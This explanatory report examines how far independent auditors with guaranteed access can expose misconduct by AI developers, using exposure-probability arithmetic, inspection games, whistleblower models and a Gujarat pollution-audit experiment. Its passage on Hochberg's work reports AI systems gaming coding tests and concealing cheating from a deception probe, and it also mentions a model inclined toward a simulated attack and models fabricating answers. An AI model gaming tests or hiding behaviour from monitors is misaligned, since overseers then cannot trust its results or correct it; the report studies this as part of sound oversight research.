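# Whether independent auditors with guaranteed access detect misconduct by AI developers

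## What it takes for an outside auditor to expose misconduct

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party examines the company's systems, records or conduct and reports a conclusion that other people rely on. So far, developers have mostly invited audits when it suited them, on terms they negotiated. That is starting to change. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December 2026 six large American companies made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year. An auditor's chance of exposing a company that has broken the rules or misled the public depends on who the auditor is, what it can see and whom it can tell.

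### Misconduct, error and unknown risk

Misconduct is a knowing breach of the law, of a public commitment or of the duty not to mislead. For example, a developer commits misconduct if it promises to disclose every large training run (the long computation that produces a new model) and then carries one out in secret, even if the resulting model is not dangerous.

An honest error can look much like misconduct from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus". The company's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with what the developer intends, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A company that published such a faulty result in good faith would not have misled anyone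 on purpose. Unknown risks are a third case. If a model has a capability that nobody has yet managed to draw out, the developer has nothing to disclose.

Whether an error is misconduct depends on what the company knew. If an engineer discovers a flaw in an evaluation and the company keeps quoting the old result, the error has become misconduct. Tests on the model would give the same results before and after the discovery, so only emails, meeting notes, incident logs or a member of staff could show that the company knew. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats error and deception as separate targets. It argues that short, cheap audits can catch mistakes and sloppy practice but are less likely to catch fraud, because the auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it.

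### Who counts as an auditor

A developer's internal safety team usually sees more than any outsider. But its members work for the company, and commercial pressure can push them to narrow an inquiry or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues think even a separate internal audit department is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

A hired model tester also comes from outside but does a narrower job than an auditor, who examines the company as well as the product. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement in-house expertise. Most of this work has consisted of testing a model through an external interface before release. Such testing may establish whether a model can help write malicious software without showing whether the company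 kept its promises.

A government inspector has legal powers that a private auditor lacks unless a statute or contract grants them. American law already provides for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. A whistleblower is an insider who already has the evidence and decides to pass it on, often at some personal sacrifice. Auditors can't arrange for a whistleblower to come forward, but they can make it more likely. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and even bounties for employees who do so.

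### Access to the model and to the company

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access to a model into levels. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and studies the outputs, much as a customer could. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities used to pick the next word or the activity of some of the model's artificial neurons. White-box access is full access, so the auditor can read the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and trace its computation. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to check for dormant harmful abilities.

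*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, and that this access provides solid evidence because auditors query the actual system, can easily repeat their queries, and see how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues stress the limits of black-box access. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The two positions are compatible because black-box access can be useful without being sufficient.

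Even white-box access is not enough to expose misconduct. Casper and colleagues treat access to methods, source code, training data and internal test results as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box", because an auditor with all of a model's weights still cannot check how the company built it. The auditor also could not learn from those weights about a second model that the company never mentioned.

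An auditor looking for broken promises needs access to the organisation. Charnock and colleagues describe three channels: infrastructure such as monitoring systems and training environments, documents such as incident reports and activity logs, and staff, whom the auditor can interview or watch at work. Much of the value comes from comparing them, since an employee's account may contradict the written procedure, and a log may contradict both. But employees who know an auditor is present may censor themselves or move a delicate conversation elsewhere. To detect a hidden training run, Brundage and colleagues suggest "compute accounting", in which auditors reconcile the company's computing power with its declared uses. They concede that this is technically hard, and that at the lower levels of their four-level assurance scale auditors will probably have to rely on what the company tells them.

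Guaranteed access is access to systems, records and staff that the developer cannot withdraw or narrow at will. An official request does not always secure it. Michigan's auditor general asked for data from the state's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software developer, FAST Enterprises, to meet requests for data from its algorithmic system. The agency failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, and later audits suffered, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They propose that a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions on access disputes, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid audit result so that a company gains nothing by stonewalling. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that the auditor draw an adverse inference whenever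 a company refuses access without adequate reason. Auditing standards in other fields already support this practice.

Freedom to report means the auditor can disclose its findings, without the developer's consent, to someone who can act on them, though not necessarily to the public. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details from the published report. The auditor would keep editorial control, state whether the redactions affect the conclusions, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or, if that fails, to a government body.

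### The exposure probability

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an audit as the market's assessment of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. Discovery depends largely on the auditor's skill and procedures, while reporting depends largely on its independence.

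DeAngelo also had a theory of what makes auditors independent, which Simunic and Stein (1986) describe in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An audit firm bids low to win a client and recovers the loss in later years, as the work gets cheaper with experience. A client can therefore pressure its auditor by threatening to leave. But a large firm that misrepresents the facts for one client risks losing many others if it is found out, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent. Simunic and Stein had doubts, noting that nobody had yet shown that audits get cheaper in this way.

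DeAngelo's definition folds access into discovery. With AI developers access is often the very point in dispute, so it helps to split discovery in two:

exposure probability = P(evidence is within reach) × P(auditor finds it, given that it is within reach) × P(auditor reports it, given that it was found)

In a hypothetical case, an auditor has broad but incomplete access, so evidence of a breach is within reach 80% of the time. The auditor finds it half the time when it is, and half of those findings survive the company's objections and reach someone who can act. The probability of exposing a breach is then only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

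Complete access would raise the result only to 0.25, while guaranteed reporting with no change in access would raise it to 0.40. More access helps little when an auditor cannot report its findings.

Repeating the audit every year also has limited benefit. If the evidence is in a system the auditor never sees, later audits will miss it too, and with these figures no number of repetitions could raise the probability of exposure above 0.8. The figures may also change when a rule changes, since a company that expects a tougher audit may behave better or hide things more carefully.

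### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is one that finds no misconduct. How far it should reassure anyone follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct before the audit and *e* the exposure probability, and assume that the auditor never accuses an innocent company. After a clean report, the chance of misconduct is

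*p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose 20 of 100 developers are guilty of misconduct. If the exposure probability is 0.2, the auditors expose 4 guilty developers and issue 96 clean reports, 16 of them to guilty companies. A clean report then lowers a reader's suspicion of a company only from 20% to about 17%. If the exposure probability is 0.8, the auditors expose 16 and issue 84 clean reports, 4 of them to guilty companies, and a clean report lowers suspicion to about 5%. The auditor in the earlier example would achieve an exposure probability of 0.8 if it found and reported everything within its reach.

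Simunic and Stein made the same calculation for company accounts. If the prior chance of a material error is 20% and tests catch 90% of such errors, a clean opinion leaves about a 2% chance of a material error. They justified leaving out false alarms by assuming that an auditor who sees a warning sign keeps testing until the matter is clear. That assumption is reasonable for a ledger but riskier for an AI developer, where the auditor has to establish what people knew and may have only a few weeks to do it.

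Suppose the weaker auditors, with an exposure probability of 0.2, also wrongly accuse one innocent company in ten. Their clean reports are almost as informative as before, leaving about an 18% chance that a company is guilty. Their accusations become much less reliable, because they accuse 4 guilty companies and 8 innocent ones, so only one adverse report in three is correct.

In practice, the reader of a report does not know how likely the auditor was to expose misconduct. Simunic and Stein pointed out that investors cannot watch the auditor work, so they rely on the firm's brand name instead. Auditors of AI developers have had little time to build one, so their readers depend more on disclosure. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit result without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods it used. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every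 report list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access.

### Six conditions

Kalkar and colleagues write that developers now largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Each of these could be arranged differently, and the cases from AI and other industries differ on six such arrangements.

1. Who chooses the auditor. A developer that makes the choice itself can shop around for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues note that this freedom has caused recurring problems in other industries.
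2. Who pays. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes only the crudest pressure, because the auditor may still be hoping for next year's contract. Kalkar and colleagues would pay auditors from a separate fund.
3. What the auditor may see, and whether the developer can narrow it halfway through. This sets the ceiling on the exposure probability.
4. Who can stop publication. Developers have legitimate secrets, among them security details that would help an attacker. The trouble starts when a right to protect secrets also covers findings that are merely embarrassing.
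5. Who gets the full report. Under the scheme of Kalkar and colleagues, the company and the body that licenses auditors would receive everything. A regulator or court would see the full record where the company has something to correct, and the public would get a structured statement of the audit's scope, result and limits.
6. What follows from a bad report. This lies outside the formula, which stops once the auditor has told someone. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee answerable for the response and have the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. If the recipients can ignore the report at no cost, an auditor may expose every breach and change nothing.

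## How reactions to scrutiny change what an audit shows

The calculations so far have treated the number of guilty developers and the auditor's chance of exposing them as fixed. But a developer that expects an audit may stop breaking the rules, or may keep breaking them and hide it more carefully. The developer's responsiveness is how much it does either. The recipient's responsiveness is how strongly a regulator, board or the public acts on what it learns, and people inside and outside the company adjust to that too.

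Economists who model these reactions often call one of the parties the "principal", but they differ on which one. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019), the principal is the authority that receives a report and decides whether to intervene. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), it is the potential wrongdoer. The terms "recipient" and "wrongdoer" avoid this ambiguity.

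### One hundred developers

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 would commit misconduct if they ignored audits. The auditor normally exposes half of the developers that commit misconduct and never accuses an innocent one. If nobody reacts to the audits, the auditor exposes 10 developers. If 10 of the 20 stop, it exposes five. If those 10 instead continue but hide their misconduct so well that the auditor catches only one of them, it exposes six in total, because it still catches five of the 10 that are careless.

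| Reaction | Guilty developers | Exposed | Missed | Guilty share of clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 10 | 11% |
| Ten stop | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Ten hide | 20 | 6 | 14 | 15% |

A regulator that saw exposures fall from ten to five or six could not tell from the count whether developers had stopped their misconduct or hidden it, since a difference of one case could easily be luck. It might declare the audits a success either way, although the auditor misses nearly three times as much misconduct when developers hide it as when they stop. Hiding also makes a clean report weaker evidence of good conduct than it would be if no developer had reacted.

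The number of offenders an auditor finds can be misleading even if nobody hides anything. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, point out that a lax and a strict monitoring regime can detect the same number of offences and so look identical to an outsider. Suppose the number of guilty developers falls steadily from 20 to zero as the exposure probability rises from zero to one. At an exposure probability of 0.2, there are 16 guilty developers and the auditor exposes 3.2 of them on average. At 0.8, there are only 4, and the auditor still exposes 3.2 on average. The lax regime therefore misses an average of 12.8 guilty developers, compared with 0.8 under the strict one. Buechel and Muehlheusser add that an inspector who would get the same number of cases under either regime prefers the lax one because it takes less effort. An auditor judged on the number of offenders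 it finds would have the same preference.

A developer can also respond by moving its safety work to wherever the auditor is looking, without stopping or hiding anything. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that divides its effort among several kinds of harm and knows how closely the auditor will follow up each one. The paper's worked example has three harms of equal size. When the auditor gives them equal attention, the developer's efforts leave about 84% of each. When the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer does too, leaving 69% of that harm and 95% of each of the others. The unweighted total is then slightly higher than under equal attention, but the result is still better for the auditor because society cares three times as much about the first harm as about either of the others. Shifting effort in this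 way is often legal, but it means that improvement on the audited measures is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere.

### Telling deterrence from concealment

An obvious precaution is to check without warning. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates companies that report a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor who verifies only some rounds. One company knows which rounds the auditor will verify. It reports honestly in those and adds five percentage points to its figure in the others, so the auditor finds no discrepancy. Picking the rounds at random does not help if the company then sees the list. When the auditor keeps the list private, some of the exaggeration falls in verified rounds and the company no longer has a perfect record. These simulations cannot show how often real companies do this.

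Surprise audits have no effect on some other tricks. In the same simulation, the auditor allows a margin for statistical noise, which is wider when the reported figure rests on fewer cases. For a reported rate near 40%, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and almost 10 with 100. A company that shrinks its sample can therefore exaggerate by five points in every round without being flagged, even if the auditor checks every round. Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor flag any report based on too small a sample, whatever the figure in it.

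Records that a company made before it knew of an audit are harder to tailor to it. If misconduct has really stopped, old and new records should differ in substance. For example, secret training runs in last year's computing logs should have no counterpart this year. If the company has only become more careful, the activity may continue under another name, or the records may thin out just as the audits begin. This evidence weakens as audits become routine, because staff then write every message knowing that an auditor may read it. The only records that the company then cannot easily avoid keeping are those it needs for its own operations, such as bills for computing power.

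A second measurement helps if it can catch what the first one misses. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out the conditions for this in a study of AI systems that cheat on their tasks, not of the companies that build them. A developer that penalises a system whenever a monitor catches it cheating may end up with an honest system or with one that cheats in ways the monitor overlooks. Fewer detections fit both outcomes. Hochberg's proposal is to compare the first monitor with another that had no part in the training. If both are equally good at catching open cheating, neither makes false accusations, and the second is better at catching concealed cheating, the expected difference between the shares they flag is

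(*d*′ − *d*) × *κ*

where *d*′ and *d* are the two monitors' chances of catching concealed cheating and *κ* is the share of cases in which it occurs.

The same arithmetic applies to the 100 developers. Suppose a second audit team exposes 60% of the careful hiders, where the first exposed 10%. If ten developers had stopped, both teams would expose five on average. If those ten were hiding instead, the first team would expose six on average and the second eleven, a difference of (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5. Comparing the two teams therefore helps distinguish hiding from stopping, whereas the first team's count alone would differ by only one.

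Agreement between the teams proves less than disagreement, because teams with the same blind spot will agree while the misconduct continues. Hochberg also warns that a system able to recognise a check can defeat the comparison, and describes Ofria's experiment with self-copying computer programs. Ofria eliminated any program that replicated faster than its parent, and the programs evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria contained them only by tracking how fast each lineage replicated over time. Some commercial products, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars, have also behaved differently under test.

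Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs suggests how much a second measurement adds. The runs trained language models to write code and penalized them whenever a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, picked up signs of deception. Hochberg looked for models that passed a visible coding test much more often than the full set of tests. Of the 119 runs with a low probe score, 75 had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the two pass rates. Scoring the same output with the original model, from before this training, flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of the 75 with the gap. Neither score flagged the other 67 runs, and 33 of those had the gap.

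Rescoring caught more than half of the failures that the first score had missed, and only the tests of actual behaviour revealed the rest. The two scores came from the same probe, so they are less independent than two audit teams would be, and a gap does not by itself prove deliberate cheating. The penalties did not backfire overall, since gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 separate runs without a penalty but in only 13 of the 90 with the heaviest one. Penalties can reduce misconduct while making a low score a less reliable sign of how much remains.

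Second measurements can also test the auditor. Researchers in Gujarat used back-checks, unannounced repeat measurements, to find out whether pollution auditors had reported truthfully.

People inside the company may know whether a practice has ended or just moved out of auditors' sight. If auditors expose less misconduct and insiders also complain less, deterrence becomes the likelier explanation, unless insiders have become more afraid to complain.

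### The inspection game

An auditor choosing how often to check and a developer choosing how often to break the rules may each try to outguess the other. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, whose applications now include accounting and environmental surveillance.

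In a simple version, the developer gains *g* from a violation and loses *F* if the auditor catches it. Each check costs the auditor *c*. If there is a violation, a check finds it with probability *d*, which is worth *B* to the auditor. The developer chooses whether to commit a violation and the auditor chooses whether to check, without seeing each other's choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which applies such a game to checks on whether AI companies remove data from their models, argues that this assumption is reasonable because audits are often unannounced.

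Let *g* = 1, *F* = 10, *d* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *B* = 20. If the auditor always checked, a violation would gain the developer 1 but carry an expected penalty of 5, so the developer would comply. The auditor would then bear the cost of checks that never find anything, so it would stop checking. The developer would then violate, and the auditor would want to check again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and in the only equilibrium both sides randomize.

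Each side's rate has to leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, a violation brings the developer *g* − *pdF* on average. This is zero when

*p* = *g*/(*dF*) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2

If the developer violates with probability *q*, a check brings the auditor *qdB* − *c*, which is zero when

*q* = *c*/(*dB*) = 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.1

Companies' decisions about whether to break the law need only look random to an observer, even if no company actually chooses at random. Rasmusen (2005) makes this point in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, a textbook chapter with a tax-auditing version of this game. With many developers, *q* can be the share that violates. If ten out of 100 violate and the other 90 do not, *q* is 10%.

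The penalty *F* appears only in the formula for the auditor's checking rate. If a government doubles it to 20, the checking rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the violation rate stays at 0.1. The heavier penalty would deter developers if the auditor kept checking at the old rate. But with fewer violations to find, the auditor would save money by checking less, and would keep cutting back until violations returned to their previous rate. In this model, violations fall only when checking becomes more attractive to the auditor, because checks are cheaper or more reliable, or because success brings a bigger reward.

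Doubling the penalty would halve the number of violations exposed, which would look like success even though misconduct stays the same. The auditor exposes a violation when it checks a guilty developer and the check succeeds. This happens for 1% of developers at the old penalty (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.5% at the new one.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game where one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad answers reduces auditing and leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. This equilibrium is not generally stable, so the two models may never settle there. They therefore keep adjusting the rewards as the models adapt, which reduced fabricated answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. Between companies and their auditors,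 similar instability would mean a cycle in which checks lapse after some quiet years, misconduct returns and a scandal brings the checks back.

Ticket inspection is a rare case where the model can be compared with real figures. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates that a transport authority should check passengers at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, and that fines would then just cover the cost of inspection. Munich's checking rate was close to this, but the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, a possibility the model leaves out.

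### Committing to check

The problem with penalties arises because the auditor can check less when misconduct seems rare. An auditor that commits in advance to a checking rate above 0.2 can no longer do this. If it announces that it will check a random quarter of developers, a violation gains a developer 1 but brings an average penalty of 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25, so a developer that believes the announcement will comply. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides, with a verifiable probability, whether to inspect. The inspector needs hardly any more checks than in the game without commitment, but the other side now obeys the law.

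The auditor should publish the rate but keep the draw secret. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company that could see the draw escaped completely.

With 100 developers, an auditor that has committed to this policy pays for 25 checks a year and, if the policy works, finds nothing. Rasmusen points out that the tax authority in this version of the game must carry out its costly audits even when the suspects obey. Someone will then propose to save the money, and if developers expect the budget to be cut after a few clean years, the announcement deters them only until then. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a study of enforcement authorities, suggests that an authority can bind itself through contracts with its employees, but that this makes it less able to adapt when violations turn out to be more or less common than it expected. A law or a multi-year contract that fixes a minimum number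 of checks could similarly bind an auditor of AI developers.

A fixed number of checks creates a problem if developers can count them. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can see each one. That party acts legally while any inspections remain, then breaks the rules in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants to commit. An auditor with three surprise visits a year should not let the company work out that no visits remain.

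Improving an auditor's checks may catch more faults than adding extra ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The book recommends raising the detection rate, for instance with automated tests, or inspecting the controls most likely to be faulty. But the 69% assumes that a fault missed this year is as easy to find next year, and a company that has watched the auditor at work may have learned where to put a fault so that it is harder to find.

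When developers can hide violations, an auditor that commits to deterring them has to check many more developers or rely on a much larger penalty. Suppose hiding a violation reduces the developer's gain from 1 to 0.7 and cuts the chance that a check detects it from 0.5 to 0.1. If the auditor checks a quarter of developers and the penalty is 10, a hidden violation brings an expected net gain of 1 − 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.45. To deter it, the auditor would have to check more than 70% of developers, or the penalty would have to rise to more than 28. Doubling the penalty would still leave hidden violations profitable, although it would make open ones much less attractive.

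Hochberg's conditions for AI systems have the same form. Concealment beats open cheating when the penalty it avoids is larger than its cost, so a heavier fine increases its advantage. A large enough fine can still stop concealed cheating, but only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest behaviour. If an auditor catches one hidden violation in ten and wrongly accuses one innocent developer in ten, honest and dishonest companies face the same expected fine, so no fine, however large, gives them a reason to be honest. Removing the reward for cheating has no such drawback in Hochberg's model, because there is then no gain for concealment to protect.

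### When the recipient reacts too closely

Chassang and Padró i Miquel show how a regulator can go wrong by acting on every report it receives when the reports come from people the wrongdoer can hurt.

The model has three parties: an authority that can intervene, a person who may misbehave, and a potential whistleblower who sees what that person does. The authority cannot verify the whistleblower's message. The wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

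If an authority investigates whenever an employee reports misconduct and never otherwise, an investigation proves that the employee talked. The wrongdoer can therefore threaten to retaliate against the employee if an investigation begins. If the threat works, the employee doesn't report, no investigation follows, and the wrongdoer never has to carry out the threat. The authority hears no complaints and may conclude that there is no misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel write that recipients who are too responsive to information "shut down communication".

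The solution is to make investigations depend less on reports. Suppose a wrongdoer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular employee has reported. If the authority investigates only after reports, an investigation raises that to 100%. If it also investigates 20% of the cases in which nobody has reported, an investigation raises it only to about 36% (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The employee can then plausibly deny reporting, and a wrongdoer who punishes people after every investigation will often punish someone who did not report. The drawback is that the authority has to carry out additional investigations that no report prompted.

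Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested the idea at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to the development research site VoxDev, the survey asked 2,245 workers about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their supervisors. Some workers answered directly. For others, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Researchers who know the random share can still estimate how common harassment is.

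Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers under direct questioning to almost 6% under better protection. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threats, the least sensitive question, rose by only 45% from 9.9%, as expected if fear had been suppressing the answers. A regulator relying on direct questions would have missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report with that protection. Protecting people who report is harder at an AI company, where perhaps five people know about a hidden training run and a random complaint protects each of them less than it protects one worker among thousands.

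Severe punishment can silence witnesses or make them less believable. In Pei and Strulovici's model, when the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, accusations carry very little information and crime is common. The wrongdoer avoids harming several people, since several accusations would lead to conviction. So a victim has reason to think there are no other victims, and each potential accuser wants to speak only if others will. Pei and Strulovici propose lighter punishment as one remedy. Their later paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), finds a similar result when a court adds up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

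### When nobody acts

The opposite failure is a recipient that files the report and does nothing. Let *a* be the share of exposed violations on which the recipient acts, and suppose the developer pays the penalty only in those cases. A violation is then unprofitable if

*p* × *d* × *a* × *F* > *g*

With the earlier figures, if an auditor checks every developer, the recipient of its findings must act on more than 20% of them to deter anyone. That threshold rises to 80% if the auditor checks only a quarter of developers, in which case the commitment to check would not deter anyone if the regulator ignored one finding in three.

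Auditors also have less reason to care. If a successful check is worth 20 to the auditor only when somebody acts on it, and the recipient acts on fewer than one finding in ten, the auditor loses more than it gains by checking, even if every developer is guilty. It may still write the report its contract requires, but it has no incentive to look hard. Professional pride or a reputation with other clients could keep it honest for a while. Insiders would need even more courage to report misconduct, since they would risk retaliation for a report that would probably change nothing.

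The recipient of an insider's report can be too responsive or not responsive enough, but this is mostly not a problem when the report comes from an auditor with guaranteed access. The developer knows who the auditor is and expects it to report, so random investigations to protect its identity would use resources without making the auditor safer. If the developer can neither dismiss the auditor nor cut off its access, a regulator can act on every well-supported finding without preventing later ones. Pei and Strulovici's argument against heavy punishment also does not apply to such an auditor, because it depends on witnesses who fear retaliation and look to each other for support. The inspection game and the developer's incentive to hide misconduct still apply, as they would with any inspector.

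An auditor whose client can threaten to leave, as in DeAngelo's theory, is in a position closer to the employee's. Blurring the regulator's response would not protect the auditor much, because the developer would have no one else to suspect. Protecting the auditor requires taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

Even a fully protected auditor may depend on people with less protection. If an engineer tells the auditor about an unreported training run, and the auditor requests that run's logs the next morning, the company will have a short list of people to suspect. An auditor that regularly requests logs from several teams can follow the tip without pointing to the engineer by waiting to include that run's logs in a routine request.

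## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors

A client that can dismiss its auditor can influence what the auditor reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India where the most polluting factories must file an environmental audit every year. Plants in the experiment no longer chose or paid their auditors. The auditors reported far more honestly, and the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution.

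### The system before the experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, could not keep up with inspections. In the mid-1990s it had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court introduced audits by private firms. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

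On paper, the scheme was strict. Each team needed four members with specified degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But the plant chose the audit firm and paid it. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants in the old system that admitted paying anything reported an average of about 24,000 rupees. Properly collecting and analysing the samples would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

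Nobody involved trusted the audit results. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mainly as a formality. Industry sued to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the reports, but lost the case.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new audit rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

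The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small margin. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the technicians would repeat. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing with the firms they checked.

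The scheme set no penalty for a bad back-check in its first year. The researchers tied pay to accuracy in the second year, with no separate bonus for finding violations. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure how much the untreated plants really polluted, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors there or use the results to set anyone's pay.

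### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants kept fine dust from boiler chimneys within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The back-checks did not show the same cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been cleaning up exactly as much as the law requires. They also included more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so these cases suggest that auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

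Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the exposure probability for a single reading.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly above the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as above it | 15.5% | 33.1% |
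| Share of violations reported, at most | 35% | 86% |
| Share of "compliant" reports that were false, at least | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows are bounds because the averages do not show how often an auditor reported a violation where the back-check found none. In the old system, a clean reading lowered the chance of a violation from 44% to 34% at best, so the regulator was right to ignore it. Under the new rules, a clean reading lowered the chance from 39% to as little as 8%.

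Reported violations more than doubled under the new rules, while the back-checks suggested that true violations had fallen slightly. A regulator who saw only the auditors' reports would have thought that the rules had made plants dirtier. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings at treated plants in the band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

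### The same auditors under both systems

The new rules offered better terms than most of the market, but attracting better auditors cannot explain why readings at treated plants showed compliance less often. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at untreated ones, compared with a gap of 15 points across all auditors.

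The comparison rules out two other explanations. If extra income had made the audit firms more scrupulous, or if they had behaved better only because researchers were studying them, their reports on untreated plants should have improved too.

A weakness of this comparison is that reported readings depend on how much a plant pollutes as well as on the auditor's honesty. Subtracting the back-check readings removes the problem but leaves far less data. The estimated effect within firms is then similar in size to the other estimates but not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The weakness probably matters little, because treated plants were becoming cleaner, which would have lowered their reported readings.

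Certified firms thus filed more honest reports for one set of plants than for another in the same season. Choosing auditors for their qualifications or reputation would not have solved the problem. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that some auditors did good work under the old system. These auditors appeared to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients suffered fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that good auditors survived by using their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator. DeAngelo expected an auditor's reputation to protect the people who rely on its reports, but plants in Gujarat may also have been able to buy the benefit of that reputation.

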